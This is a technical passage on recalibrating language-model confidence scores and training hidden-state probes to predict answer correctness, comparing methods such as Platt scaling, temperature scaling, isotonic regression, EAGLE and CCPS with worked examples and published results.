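A badly calibrated score can be easy to repair. The researcher takes answers already marked right or wrong, fits a function that converts the model's score into the observed chance of being correct, and applies that function to new answers. This is called *scalar recalibration* if the score is the function's only input. Comparing a probe with a recalibrated score is fairer than comparing it with the raw score, because the probe and the recalibration function are both fitted to labels.

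### Platt scaling

*Platt scaling* fits a logistic curve to the score $s$:

$$\hat{c} = \sigma(a\,s + b)$$

John Platt proposed the method in 1999 for support vector machines, an older kind of classifier whose scores aren't probabilities. The researcher chooses $a$ and $b$ to minimize log loss on labelled answers kept out of the final test. For a language model, the best choice for $s$ is the log-odds of the MSP $m$, $\log\frac{m}{1-m}$.

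Suppose the fit gives $a = 0.4$ and $b = -0.2$. An MSP of 0.95 has log-odds of 2.94, and 0.4 × 2.94 − 0.2 is 0.98, which the logistic function turns into 0.73. An MSP of 0.60 has log-odds of 0.41 and becomes 0.49. The slope below 1 pulls extreme scores toward 0.5, and the negative $b$ lowers every score. With two options, a slope of 0.4 has the same effect as dividing the logits by 2.5, the correction Kadavath and colleagues applied to their fine-tuned models.

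Using the MSP as $s$ works less well than using its log-odds. With log-odds, setting $a = 1$ and $b = 0$ leaves an already calibrated score unchanged, which no choice of $a$ and $b$ can do with the MSP. The curve also maps very high scores such as 0.999 and 0.99999 to nearly the same value, although they are far apart in log-odds.

*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of recalibration methods in nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular data and images. For two-class problems, Platt scaling on log-odds was among the three best methods, while Platt scaling on raw probabilities made predictions worse in the largest group of experiments. The other two top methods are closely related to Platt scaling on log-odds: beta calibration, which gives $\log m$ and $\log(1-m)$ separate slopes, and quadratic scaling, which adds a squared log-odds term. The benchmark contains no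 language models, so its ranking is only a guide here.

At the best $b$, the derivative of the log loss with respect to $b$ is zero, which means that

$$\sum_i (\hat{c}_i - y_i) = 0$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average recalibrated score therefore equals the model's accuracy on the calibration answers. If that accuracy was 80% and the model gets only 50% of a new dataset right, the recalibrated scores will be too high on average, unless the raw scores drop by just the right amount.

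The number of labels matters for the same reason. When 70% of the answers are correct, the standard error of the estimated accuracy is about 5 percentage points with 100 labels and about 1.4 with 1,000.

### Isotonic regression

*Isotonic regression* assumes only that the curve never falls as the score rises. The usual algorithm sorts the answers by score and initially assigns 1 to each correct answer and 0 to each wrong one. Wherever a value is lower than the one before it, the algorithm merges the two and gives both their average. It repeats this until the values never decrease.

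Isotonic regression on the ten invented answers from the first section merges those with MSPs of 0.60 (correct) and 0.70 (wrong) and gives both 0.50. It also merges those at 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90, two of which are correct, and gives all three 0.67. The two answers with the lowest MSPs get 0 and the three with the highest get 1. Platt scaling on the same answers gives $a = 1.21$ and $b = -1.28$.

| Metric | MSP | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
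|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.204 | 0.169 | 0.117 |
| Log loss | 0.595 | 0.502 | 0.330 |
| AUROC | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.896 |
| AURC | 0.189 | 0.189 | 0.158 |

Isotonic regression looks best in the table only because both methods were scored on the answers they were fitted to, and it had more freedom to match them. It assigns a probability of 1 to every answer with an MSP of at least 0.92, so a single wrong answer in that range would make its log loss on new answers infinite.

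More labels reduce this problem, but isotonic regression and histogram binning need many more than Platt scaling does. Histogram binning replaces each score with the accuracy in its bin. If a thousand labels are spread evenly over ten bins, each bin has 100, so its accuracy is uncertain by about 5 percentage points. Berta and colleagues found that binning methods ranked well on ECE but often made the Brier score worse. A variant of isotonic regression that uses sloping lines instead of steps did better than the standard version.

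When there are several options, researchers sometimes fit one isotonic curve per option. *Are Graph Neural Networks Miscalibrated?* (2019) notes that this can change the predicted class, although it rarely did in that paper's experiments. Fitting one curve to the score of the model's chosen answer avoids the problem.

### Temperature scaling

*Temperature scaling* divides every logit by the same constant $T$ before the softmax:

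$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the inverse of the $\beta$ in the previous section, so values above 1 flatten the distribution. For multiple-choice questions, the researcher picks the $T$ that minimizes the average log loss of the correct option. The derivative of the loss on one question with respect to $\beta$ is $\mathbb{E}[z] - z_y$, where $z_y$ is the correct option's logit and $\mathbb{E}[z]$ is the mean logit under the temperature-scaled probabilities. At the best temperature, $z_y$ and $\mathbb{E}[z]$ are therefore equal when averaged over all questions. The second derivative is the variance of the logits under the same probabilities, which can't be negative, so the loss is convex in $\beta$ and a simple search finds the best value.

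Temperature scaling fits only one parameter, so it needs little data but can't correct much. With two options, it is Platt scaling with $b = 0$, so a maximum softmax probability (MSP) of 0.5 stays at 0.5 at any temperature. With four options, the MSP can't drop below 0.25, even on misleading questions where the model does worse than guessing.

### Why a rescaled score keeps its ranking

Let $g$ be a strictly increasing function, such as a Platt curve with a positive slope. For any two answers,

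$$s_i > s_j \iff g(s_i) > g(s_j)$$

and equal scores stay equal. AUROC and AURC depend only on this order, so neither changes. ECE, Brier score and log loss depend on the numerical values, and a suitable $g$ can improve all three.

There is a limit to that improvement as well. Let $\pi(s)$ be the chance that an answer with score $s$ is correct. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[(s-y)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(s-\pi(s))^2] + \mathbb{E}[\pi(s)(1-\pi(s))]$$

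The left side is the Brier score. The first term on the right is the calibration error, which replacing $s$ with $\pi(s)$ removes. The second is the *refinement error*. Any function that maps different scores to different values leaves it unchanged, and Berta and colleagues point out that no function of the score can reduce it. Only further information can reduce it, by separating answers that have the same score but different chances of being correct. The part of the refinement error that comes from such answers is the grouping loss, which is measured in a later section.

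Some recalibration functions aren't strictly increasing. If the raw score ranks answers worse than chance, the Platt fit can have a negative slope, which reverses the order and turns an AUROC of 0.45 into 0.55. Quadratic scaling can rise and then fall, which reorders some answers. Isotonic regression creates ties. In the ten-answer example, the three pairs it tied had all been in the wrong order, so each went from counting zero to counting half, and AUROC rose to 0.896. On new answers, it will also tie pairs that were in the right order, and each of those will go from counting one to counting half.

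Rounding creates ties too. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, every probability above about 0.998 rounds to exactly 1. Its log-odds are then infinite, and the ranking among the most confident answers is lost before recalibration. Saving the logits, or log-probabilities computed at higher precision, is safer.

### How temperature scaling reorders questions

Temperature scaling never changes which option is on top, so the model's answers and accuracy stay the same. With more than two options, however, it can change which of two questions has the higher MSP. After scaling, the MSP is

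$$m_T = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{i \ge 2} (p_i/p_1)^{1/T}}$$

which depends on every option's probability.

Suppose one question has two options at 0.5 each, and another has a top option at 0.45 and eleven others at 0.05 each. A temperature of 0.5 squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. The first question's MSP stays at 0.5. The second's rises from 0.45 to 0.2025 / (0.2025 + 11 × 0.0025), or about 0.88, so the second question now has the higher MSP.

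Overconfident models need temperatures above 1, which also reorder questions. Applying a temperature of 2 to the sharpened distributions reverses the example, so the MSP of 0.88 drops to 0.45, below the tie at 0.5.

Temperature scaling can change how the maximum softmax probability (MSP) ranks predictions when there are more than two answer options. It can't do so with two options, because the MSP then determines the whole distribution. The new ranking may be better or worse, and any improvement comes from the other options' probabilities, which the raw MSP ignores. A probe with a higher AUROC than the raw MSP may therefore have no advantage over the temperature-scaled MSP.

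### How miscalibrated chat models are

The 2025 version of the study by Plaut and colleagues covers 15 chat models, one more than the 2024 version, and also finds that the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is miscalibrated but still predicts correctness. In the 2024 version, the MSP ranked answers significantly better than chance in 99 of 100 tests on the ten most accurate models. However, the MSP was not always more predictive in more accurate models. SOLAR 10.7B answered 67% of the questions correctly but had an average AUROC of only 59.9%, while Llama 3 8B answered 59% correctly and had an average of 71.2%.

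A score that ranks answers well can be useful without calibration. Plaut and colleagues let the models decline to answer when the MSP was below a threshold, and awarded 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −2 for a mistake. They set each model's threshold with 20 labelled questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 1.7 to 27.0 points per 100 questions, and GPT-4 Turbo's from 60.0 to 65.2. Twenty labelled questions worked almost as well as half of all the questions, but ten worked much worse.

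In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how calibration changes as post-training turns a base model into an assistant, using the average token probability of an answer as its confidence. On TriviaQA, Olmo 2 7B had an ECE of 0.163 after supervised fine-tuning on example responses. This rose to 0.196 after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to favour preferred responses over rejected ones, and to 0.212 after reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. Increasing model size reduced miscalibration but didn't eliminate it. The ECE of Qwen2.5's chat models fell from 0.341 at 7 billion parameters to 0.209 at 72 billion.

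Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five base models with their chat versions on 22,267 factual questions. The base models had ECEs between 0.02 and 0.10, and the chat versions between 0.26 and 0.40. Two of the paper's tables show much higher ECEs after post-training, but they contradict each other, so only the direction of the result is reliable. One table lists the base version of Mistral 7B as answering 52.3% of all the questions correctly, while the other lists 28.5% and 45.1% on the two datasets that make up the total.

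Some of the overconfidence comes from the chat format. For three model pairs, Huang and colleagues counted wrong answers given with a confidence of at least 0.95, with and without chat formatting in the prompt. Without it, the chat models still made 4 to 14 times as many of these errors as the base models. But removing the formatting eliminated 49% to 85% of the increase over the base models, so the counts don't support the paper's claim that the changed weights account for the vast majority of it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites a related finding that chat models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from the user. The answers used for recalibration should therefore come from the same prompt format as the answers to be scored.

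Supervised fine-tuning can also improve calibration. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), supervised fine-tuning gave much better calibration than reinforcement learning, which raised accuracy more but left the model overconfident. According to the paper, reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses the model already produces, and those already ended in near-certain decisions. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on identical data and found good calibration after supervised fine-tuning and worse after DPO. However, its DPO training used an empty string as the rejected response for trivia and arithmetic questions, so the training data for those questions never paired a right answer with a wrong one.

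These results seem to conflict with those for Olmo 2, whose ECE was already 0.163 after supervised fine-tuning. The training data is a likely explanation. *Know When You're Wrong* fine-tuned on correct answers to the kinds of questions it later tested, and the fine-tuning loss on a one-token answer is the same log loss that temperature scaling minimizes. General instruction tuning trains a model to imitate many kinds of responses, most of which have nothing to do with its chance of answering a trivia question correctly.

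### Using the base model as a reference

If base models are better calibrated than their chat versions, they could help correct the chat models' confidence without labels. Tan and colleagues give the chat model's answer to its base model and use the average probability the base model assigns to the answer's tokens as the confidence score. This method, BaseCal-ReEval, requires running a second model. BaseCal-Proj avoids most of that extra computation by training a linear map to convert the chat model's final hidden states into the base model's. Applying the base model's unembedding matrix and a softmax to the result gives approximate base-model probabilities.

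The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on four sets of open-ended questions. Each cell gives the ECE followed by the Brier score. Only temperature scaling used correctness labels.

| Dataset | Raw score | Temperature scaling | BaseCal-ReEval | BaseCal-Proj |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.173 / 0.209 | 0.023 / 0.170 | 0.031 / 0.172 | 0.039 / 0.185 |
| Natural Questions | 0.453 / 0.388 | 0.046 / 0.174 | 0.246 / 0.235 | 0.249 / 0.236 |
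| WebQuestions | 0.383 / 0.380 | 0.093 / 0.245 | 0.187 / 0.274 | 0.209 / 0.276 |
| SQuAD | 0.526 / 0.455 | 0.091 / 0.182 | 0.296 / 0.276 | 0.313 / 0.282 |

Fitting a single temperature removes most of the calibration error on all four datasets. The base model is nearly as well calibrated on TriviaQA but has large calibration errors on the other three. A model that is well calibrated on its own answers may still be poorly calibrated on answers that another model wrote.

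Temperature scaling loses much of its advantage when the labels come from a different dataset. Tan and colleagues found that its ECE was then 0.089 higher on average, while BaseCal-Proj's hardly changed. They attribute this to the difference in accuracy between datasets, the same weakness that appears in the Platt equation. But the four temperature-scaled ECEs in the table average 0.063, so a temperature from another dataset would give an ECE of roughly 0.15, still below BaseCal-Proj's average of 0.20.

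The results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, are harder to interpret. For Llama, BaseCal-ReEval and temperature scaling had similar ECEs (0.038 and 0.031), but BaseCal-ReEval had a much lower Brier score (0.147 versus 0.202). That would suggest the base model is better at telling right answers from wrong ones. However, the paper also tested DACA, which fits a temperature without labels. It does this by matching the chat model's probabilities to the base model's on questions where the two agree. For Qwen2.5 7B, the ECE was 0.070 with DACA and 0.226 with the temperature fitted with labels. Labels shouldn't make the fit that much worse, so the two methods may have started from different scores, and the Brier comparison for Llama may have the same problem.

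### Temperatures that depend on the input

A single temperature treats every question alike, although a model may be overconfident in medicine and well calibrated in geography. A more flexible method predicts a separate temperature for each question from its hidden state $h$, for example

$$T(h) = e^{w^\top h + b}$$

where the exponential keeps the temperature positive. The researcher fits $w$ and $b$ to labelled answers.

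Predicting a temperature for each question from the hidden state goes beyond scalar recalibration. Suppose two questions each have two options and an MSP of 0.80. If the predicted temperatures are 1 and 4, the first keeps its 0.80 and the second drops to 0.59, whereas any function of the MSP alone would give both the same score. With a suitable temperature, the confidence in a two-option answer can be anything between 0.5 and 1, so the method is effectively a probe that can't go below 0.5. If it improves AUROC, the improvement may come from the hidden state, so a fair comparison has to count the method as a probe. BaseCal-Proj also computes its score from hidden states, though it learns without correctness labels.

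A temperature that depends on more than one number, all computed from the output distribution (logit entropy, for example), belongs with the *fitted output baselines*, which are predictors of correctness trained only on such quantities.

Fitting a separate curve for each dataset also adds information about which dataset a question comes from. This can help because a shared curve can leave individual datasets poorly calibrated. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) found that isotonic regression left an average ECE of 5% to 6% within individual domains of corrupted photographs, even for domains included in the calibration data. But if an MSP of 0.80 becomes 0.60 in one dataset and 0.85 in another, the order of the pooled answers changes. The pooled AUROC can then rise even though every curve is strictly increasing and no dataset's own AUROC has changed. Reporting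 AUROC separately for each dataset prevents this rise from being mistaken for better error detection.

More flexible methods also overfit more easily. In Berta and colleagues' tests, matrix scaling, which fits $K(K+1)$ parameters for $K$ classes, barely improved on a single temperature. A version with the same number of parameters but stronger safeguards against overfitting came first among the multiclass methods. Predicting a temperature from a hidden state of 4,096 numbers takes 4,097 parameters, as many as a linear probe, and needs the same safeguards.

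## Training a probe to predict whether the answer is correct

A researcher often has only a few thousand labelled answers for fitting the thousands of weights in a linear probe. Such a probe can look excellent in an experiment and fail on new questions. The usual procedure guards against this in seven steps:

1. Let the model answer several thousand questions.
2. Mark every answer as correct or wrong.
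3. Store the hidden state at one token position, for every layer.
4. Split the questions into a training, a validation and a test set.
5. Fit a regularized logistic regression to the training set, one for each layer.
6. Choose the layer and the strength of the regularization on the validation set.
7. Score the chosen probe on the test set, once.

### Generating and grading answers

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* followed these steps with two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, and about 10,000 training questions from TriviaQA. The prompt and sampling settings should match those the model will run with in deployment. When the sampling temperature was raised from 0.6 to 1.5, the best probe for Ministral moved from layer 20 to layer 24.

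Multiple-choice answers are easy to grade, but open-ended ones need a judge, usually another language model. String matching is too strict because it rejects aliases and more specific answers. In an audit of 200 answers, string rules flagged 19 decisions by the study's grader, Qwen3-32B, and the grader was right in 18 of them. Other graders are less reliable. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*, cite a test in which GPT-4's estimates of accuracy differed from those of human annotators by 4.5% on average, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's by 8.7%.

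Grading errors distort the probabilities that the probe learns. Suppose the grader accepts a share $f_p$ of the wrong answers and rejects a share $f_n$ of the correct ones. An answer with a true chance $\pi$ of being correct then gets the label "correct" with probability

$$q = (1-f_n)\,\pi + f_p\,(1-\pi)$$

If the grader marks 8% of wrong answers as correct ($f_p = 0.08$) and 2% of correct answers as wrong ($f_n = 0.02$), an answer with a 0.10 chance of being correct has a 0.17 chance of being marked correct. A probe that outputs 0.17 for such answers will look perfectly calibrated on the test set, because the same grader marked that too. Only a comparison with human grades can reveal the error. For a sample of 500 TriviaQA answers, the self-distillation study reviewed all 214 that didn't exactly match a reference answer. It corrected two grades, and the probe's ECE stayed at 0.036.

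The same audit found that ECE is unstable in small samples. The probe's ECE was 0.015 on all 10,000 answers, but ranged from 0.028 to 0.053 across ten random samples of 500. ECE counts chance differences between score and accuracy in each bin as errors, whichever direction they go, so small samples make the probe's calibration look worse than it is.

### Splitting by question

If a study samples ten answers per question and splits the answers at random, most test questions will also be in the training set. The probe can then do well by recognizing questions the model usually gets right. Splitting by question prevents this, but the same fact may still appear in two differently worded questions, so paraphrases are worth searching for as well as exact copies.

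*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* found many question identifiers in more than one split, but exact matching and a language-model judge showed that they belonged to different questions. For its experiment on mathematics, the study also removed training questions that appeared in the test benchmarks. It couldn't rule out overlap between its questions and the language model's training data. If the language model was trained on the probe's training questions, it probably answers them more accurately than new ones, and the probe's scores may be too high on new questions.

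Ten answers to one question aren't ten independent observations, so both studies sample whole questions, with all their answers, when they compute confidence intervals.

### Fitting the weights

The probe minimizes log loss plus a penalty on large weights:

$$\min_{w,b}\; -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big[\,y_i\log\hat{c}_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-\hat{c}_i)\,\big] + \lambda \lVert w\rVert^2$$

Here $\hat{c}_i$ is the probe's score for answer $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The penalty is essential when there are fewer answers than entries in the hidden state. With 1,000 answers and 4,096 entries, some choice of weights will almost always separate the correct answers from the wrong ones perfectly, even if the labels are random. Without a penalty, the weights would then grow without limit and push every training score toward 0 or 1. Too strong a penalty pulls all the scores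 toward the model's overall accuracy. The self-distillation study tried eleven strengths for each layer, and the strengths selected for its two models differed by a factor of 200, so a setting copied from another paper may be far off.

Class weighting is another way to spoil the probabilities. When most answers are correct, researchers sometimes give the wrong ones more weight so that both classes count equally. This multiplies the odds that the probe learns by the ratio of the two weights:

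$$\frac{\hat{c}}{1-\hat{c}} = \frac{w_{\text{correct}}}{w_{\text{wrong}}}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

If 80% of the training answers are correct, giving both classes equal total weight means weighting each correct answer a quarter as much as each incorrect one. An answer with a true chance of 0.80 of being correct then gets a score of 0.50, and one with a true chance of 0.95 gets 0.83. The ranking hardly changes, so AUROC doesn't reveal the distortion. Discarding some of the correct answers to balance the classes has the same effect. Adding the logarithm of the weight ratio (here log 4, or 1.39) to $b$ approximately restores the probabilities, but it is simpler to leave the classes unweighted.

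### Why log loss favours calibrated scores

Suppose a probe gives the same score $c$ to a group of answers, and a share $\pi$ of them is correct. Their average log loss is

$$-\pi\log c - (1-\pi)\log(1-c)$$

The derivative of the average log loss with respect to $c$ is zero only at $c = \pi$. If 70% of answers are correct, a score of 0.7 gives an average loss of 0.61, and a score of 0.9 gives 0.76. The average loss is therefore lowest when the probe's score matches the observed frequency of correct answers, and overconfidence increases it even when most answers are correct.

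In practice, every answer has a different hidden state, and one set of weights has to serve them all. Without the penalty, the best fit satisfies

$$\sum_i(\hat{c}_i - y_i) = 0, \qquad \sum_i(\hat{c}_i - y_i)\,h_i = 0$$

The equation on the left, which also holds for Platt scaling, makes the average score equal the accuracy on the training set. The equation on the right means that the probe's errors have no linear relationship with any entry of the hidden state. A penalty on $w$ relaxes only the equation on the right. Both equations describe only the training data, so calibration on new questions still needs testing.

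The raw MSP lacks this advantage because it was not fitted to these labels. Pretraining minimizes log loss on the next token in ordinary text, and post-training optimizes chat models for other objectives.

### Choosing the layer

A researcher who tests a probe on each of 40 layers and reports the best test result will overstate how good the probe is. With 500 test answers, half of them correct, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.02. If all 40 probes were equally good and their errors independent, the highest measured AUROC would exceed the true value by about 0.04 on average. Probes on neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the real overstatement is smaller, but it could still change the outcome of a close comparison with an output-based score.

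The same problem can affect tests on other datasets. In an earlier version of the self-distillation study, probes were chosen partly on validation questions from EntityQuestions and NQ-open, two of the three datasets used to test transfer. The current version uses only TriviaQA to choose them. Qwen's probe stayed the same, but Ministral's changed, and its ECE on EntityQuestions rose from 0.024 to 0.043. Validation data may also not be enough to choose between probes. For Qwen, 40 configurations had almost the same Brier score on TriviaQA, but their ECE on NQ-open was as high as 0.164, compared with 0.078 for the chosen one.

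### What the probe should predict

The meaning of a probe's score depends on the labels used to train it. For a comparison with the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the labels should record whether each particular answer is correct. A probe can instead learn from the share of correct answers among several samples for each question, which lets it estimate P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer. This estimate is useful when a system has to decide whether to look something up before the model answers, but it can't distinguish a correct answer from an incorrect one to the same question.

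Semantic entropy is a third possible target. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* mentions such probes, which Kossen and colleagues introduced in 2024 to save the computation that repeated sampling requires. The researcher samples several answers to each training question, computes their semantic entropy and trains the probe to predict it from one hidden state. No one has to grade the answers. But like semantic entropy, the probe misses errors that the model repeats in every sample.

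Probes can also be trained to predict human uncertainty instead of correctness. In *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026) studied 30 open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. They used 421 general-knowledge questions that older adults had answered in an earlier psychology experiment. They measured group disagreement by the entropy of the human answers across the four options, and individual uncertainty by the average response time. For each layer, they fitted a linear regression to predict these measures from the hidden state at the last prompt token, using ten-fold cross-validation.

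They report that human-like uncertainty was easier to detect in the hidden states than in the logits, where the correlation with human uncertainty was generally weak to moderate. The comparison favours the hidden states, because their regressions were fitted to the human data, while each output measure, such as entropy or top probability, was used alone and without fitting. A regression on all the output measures together would be a fairer comparison. The result is also weak evidence about correctness, since a model may correctly answer a question that divides people, or make the same mistake as nearly everyone.

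### Before, at or after the answer

The last prompt token is the natural position to probe for a one-letter answer, but the choice of position matters more for open-ended answers. The hidden state at that token is computed before the model samples an answer, so the probe gives every answer sampled from the same prompt the same score. Hidden states at later positions contain information about the particular answer, but they are only available once the model has written it.

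The self-distillation study compared seven positions, including the first token after the reasoning, the last token before the answer, the tokens of the answer itself and the token where the model states its confidence. It chose the last token before the answer, which was close to the best in every setting. By then, the answer has often already appeared in the reasoning.

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) compared probes applied before and after the model answered, using five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Kale prompted each model to estimate how likely it was to solve a problem and, after it had answered, how likely the answer was to be correct. The probes took the hidden state at the end of each prompt as input. On factual questions, the AUROC rose from 0.696 before the answer to 0.756 after it, and the ECE fell from 0.161 to 0.104. The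 AUROC also rose from 0.628 to 0.722 on logic and from 0.634 to 0.668 on mathematics.

Waiting for the answer made confidence estimation take 2.2 to 2.5 times as much computation. Kale therefore trained another predictor to estimate the later probe's score from the earlier hidden state. On factual questions, this predictor had an AUROC of 0.731 and an ECE of 0.133, about halfway between the two probes' results. The later probe's scores were better training targets than the correctness labels, perhaps because a score of 0.6 or 0.9 is less noisy than a single right-or-wrong label.

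In the forecasting study, probing later in the response made hardly any difference to the ranking. Probes at the end of the prompt already had an AUROC of about 0.76, the same as the study's final probe, which reads the model's reasoning until late in the response. The prompts contained news articles, and the model usually settled on a forecast before it began to reason.

### Probes compared with verbalized confidence

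The table compares probes with the confidence models state in words. The Qwen results come from the self-distillation study, which trained its probe only on TriviaQA. The other three rows come from the forecasting study, whose own model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, was specially trained in forecasting, unlike the two GLM models.

| Model and questions | ECE, verbalized | ECE, probe | AUROC, verbalized | AUROC, probe |
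|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, TriviaQA | 0.178 | 0.015 | 0.825 | 0.948 |
| Qwen3-14B, EntityQuestions | 0.529 | 0.014 | 0.812 | 0.913 |
| Qwen3-14B, NQ-open | 0.436 | 0.078 | 0.705 | 0.826 |
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B, forecasts | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, forecasts | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.669 | 0.768 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, forecasts | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.691 | 0.783 |

The probes have a lower ECE in every row, but for different reasons. Eternis-Forecaster's stated probabilities rank its forecasts as well as the probe does, so the problem is their scale, which a fitted curve might correct. The study didn't fit a curve to these forecasts, but it did for a Qwen model that had learned to state calibrated confidence on mathematics. After recalibration, that model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.125, compared with 0.143 for the probe.

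For Qwen on TriviaQA, isotonic regression lowered the ECE of the stated confidence from 0.178 to 0.013, slightly below the probe's. It couldn't improve the ranking, and the recalibrated confidence still had a Brier score of 0.128, well above the probe's 0.081. The curve also failed to transfer to the other three datasets, where its ECE averaged 0.274 and the probe's averaged 0.056. So this probe used information that the stated confidence lacked. Much of that information is about which questions the model can answer. A later section separates this from the ability to pick out the model's wrong answers.

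The GLM models sometimes wrote an answer or a probability in the middle of their reasoning, where the probe could pick it up. With these cases removed, GLM-4.5-Air's probe still had an AUROC 0.110 higher than the model's stated confidence. For GLM-4.7-Flash the difference was 0.055, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.111.

Kale also found better calibration and ranking with probes than with verbalized confidence. After the answer, the probes' ECE was 0.17 lower on factual questions, 0.18 lower on logic and 0.06 lower on mathematics. But Kale selected the examples so that neither correct nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of a dataset. This favours the probe, because it was trained on the artificial mix and the stated confidence was not. The probe's scores would probably be miscalibrated in ordinary use, for the same reason as with class weighting. Kale also chose each layer by its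 ECE on a validation set of only about 108 answers, far fewer than the 500 that gave unstable values in the self-distillation study.

The self-distillation study then trained a model to state the probe's scores itself. It replaced the confidence figures in Qwen's own responses with those scores and fine-tuned the base model on the edited text. On the three datasets other than TriviaQA, the ECE of the stated confidence fell from 0.542 to 0.113. Replacing the figures with the share of correct samples instead gave an ECE of 0.227, even though that share is closer to the model's true accuracy on each training question. The paper's explanation is that a model can learn to state what its hidden states already encode, but can only memorize the rest.

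### At what depth the signal is readable

Probes tend to work best somewhat past the middle of the network. The self-distillation study places the best region at 60–65% of the depth, but the layers it lists span roughly 53% to 71% (layers 21 to 27 of 40 in Qwen and 20 to 24 of 34 in Ministral). Calibration on other datasets got worse in layers closer to the output. In the 36-layer forecasting model, probes on layers 19 to 24 ranked answers best.

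Kale found the lowest ECE around layers 16 to 24 and also saw calibration deteriorate near the output. These figures are averages by layer number, so they are a poor guide to relative depth. Layer 24 is three quarters of the way through Llama 3.1 8B but less than 40% of the way through Qwen3-32B.

Kale interprets the pattern as a sign that the model encodes its confidence before it commits to an answer. A linear probe can also do worse in a late layer because the same information has become harder to read with a single set of weights, or because late layers contain more details of the training questions that the probe can overfit to. The probe's performance across layers isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

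The form of the probe matters as well as the layer. In the forecasting study, each probe combined hidden states from many tokens into one score. Attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token, ranked forecasts well but were overconfident. Covariance probes, which measure how learned combinations of activations vary together across the text, ranked them equally well and were much better calibrated.

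### EAGLE: combining ratings from several layers

*Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs with Expectation of Aggregated Internal Belief* (Xiao, Dou and colleagues, 2025) proposes EAGLE, which uses hidden states without training a probe. The model first answers the question, then receives a second prompt containing its answer and a request to rate it from 0 (very likely incorrect) to 9 (very likely correct). EAGLE takes the hidden state from each of the last several layers at the position just before the rating and multiplies each by the unembedding matrix. It averages the resulting logits across layers, applies a softmax to the ten digits only, and computes the expected rating.

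If the digits 9, 7 and 3 get probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the expected rating is 7.2, or 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. Using only the most probable digit, 9, would give a confidence of 1.

For Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, the most probable digit from the final layer had an ECE of 0.279. Using the expected rating from that layer lowered the ECE to 0.188, and averaging over several layers lowered it to 0.017. Ranking improved far less, with an AUROC of 0.615 for EAGLE and 0.606 for P(True), in which the model judges whether its answer is true. The gains in ranking were larger for the biggest models, such as Qwen2.5 72B, for which EAGLE's AUROC averaged 0.648 over three datasets and the best other method's averaged 0.578.

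Much of the improvement in ECE could come from rescaling. When layers favour different digits, averaging their logits flattens the distribution and lowers an overconfident rating, much as a higher temperature would. Xiao and colleagues tuned the settings on labelled questions, so the number of layers may have acted as a fitted temperature. Applying a fitted temperature to the final layer's ratings would test this, but they don't report that baseline.

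They also found that averaging probabilities instead of logits gave very poor calibration, with an ECE of 0.846 for Qwen2.5 7B on grade-school mathematics. An error that large means nearly all the scores were at the wrong end of the scale. This may be because the probabilities were taken over the full vocabulary, and the digits receive little probability in earlier layers. The comparison therefore may not show that averaging logits is better.

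EAGLE worked best with the final layers, unlike the trained probes. This may be because the unembedding matrix fits the last layer's hidden states, whereas a trained probe can learn separate weights for each layer.

### CCPS: testing how easily the answer changes

Khanmohammadi and colleagues measure how far they have to push the final hidden state before the model would write something else. Their method, CCPS, works on each token $t$ of the answer:

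1. Take the final hidden state $h$ that produced the token.
2. Find the direction in which the token's probability falls fastest.
3. Move $h$ in that direction by 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 units, and compute the logits after each move.
4. Summarize the original and changed outputs in 75 numbers, including the entropy, the top-two margin and the distance at which another token takes the lead.
5. Feed these numbers to a small neural network trained on correctness labels.

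If the logits are the product of $h$ and the unembedding matrix $W_U$, the direction in step 2 is

$$d \;\propto\; W_U^\top (p - e_t)$$

where $p$ contains the output probabilities and $e_t$ is 1 for the chosen token and 0 for all others. When only two tokens have any real probability, the distance needed to make them switch places is

$$\varepsilon = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\lVert u_1 - u_2\rVert}$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the tokens' rows in the unembedding matrix. This is the difference between their logits, adjusted for how similar the two rows are.

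Moving $h$ by $\varepsilon$ in the direction $d$ changes the logits by $\varepsilon W_U d$. This change depends only on the output probabilities, the chosen token and a matrix that is the same for every question, so the changed outputs contain no information from earlier layers that isn't already in the output distribution. CCPS is therefore closer to a sophisticated baseline fitted to the model's outputs than to a probe on a middle layer, although a few of its 75 numbers describe the hidden state itself.

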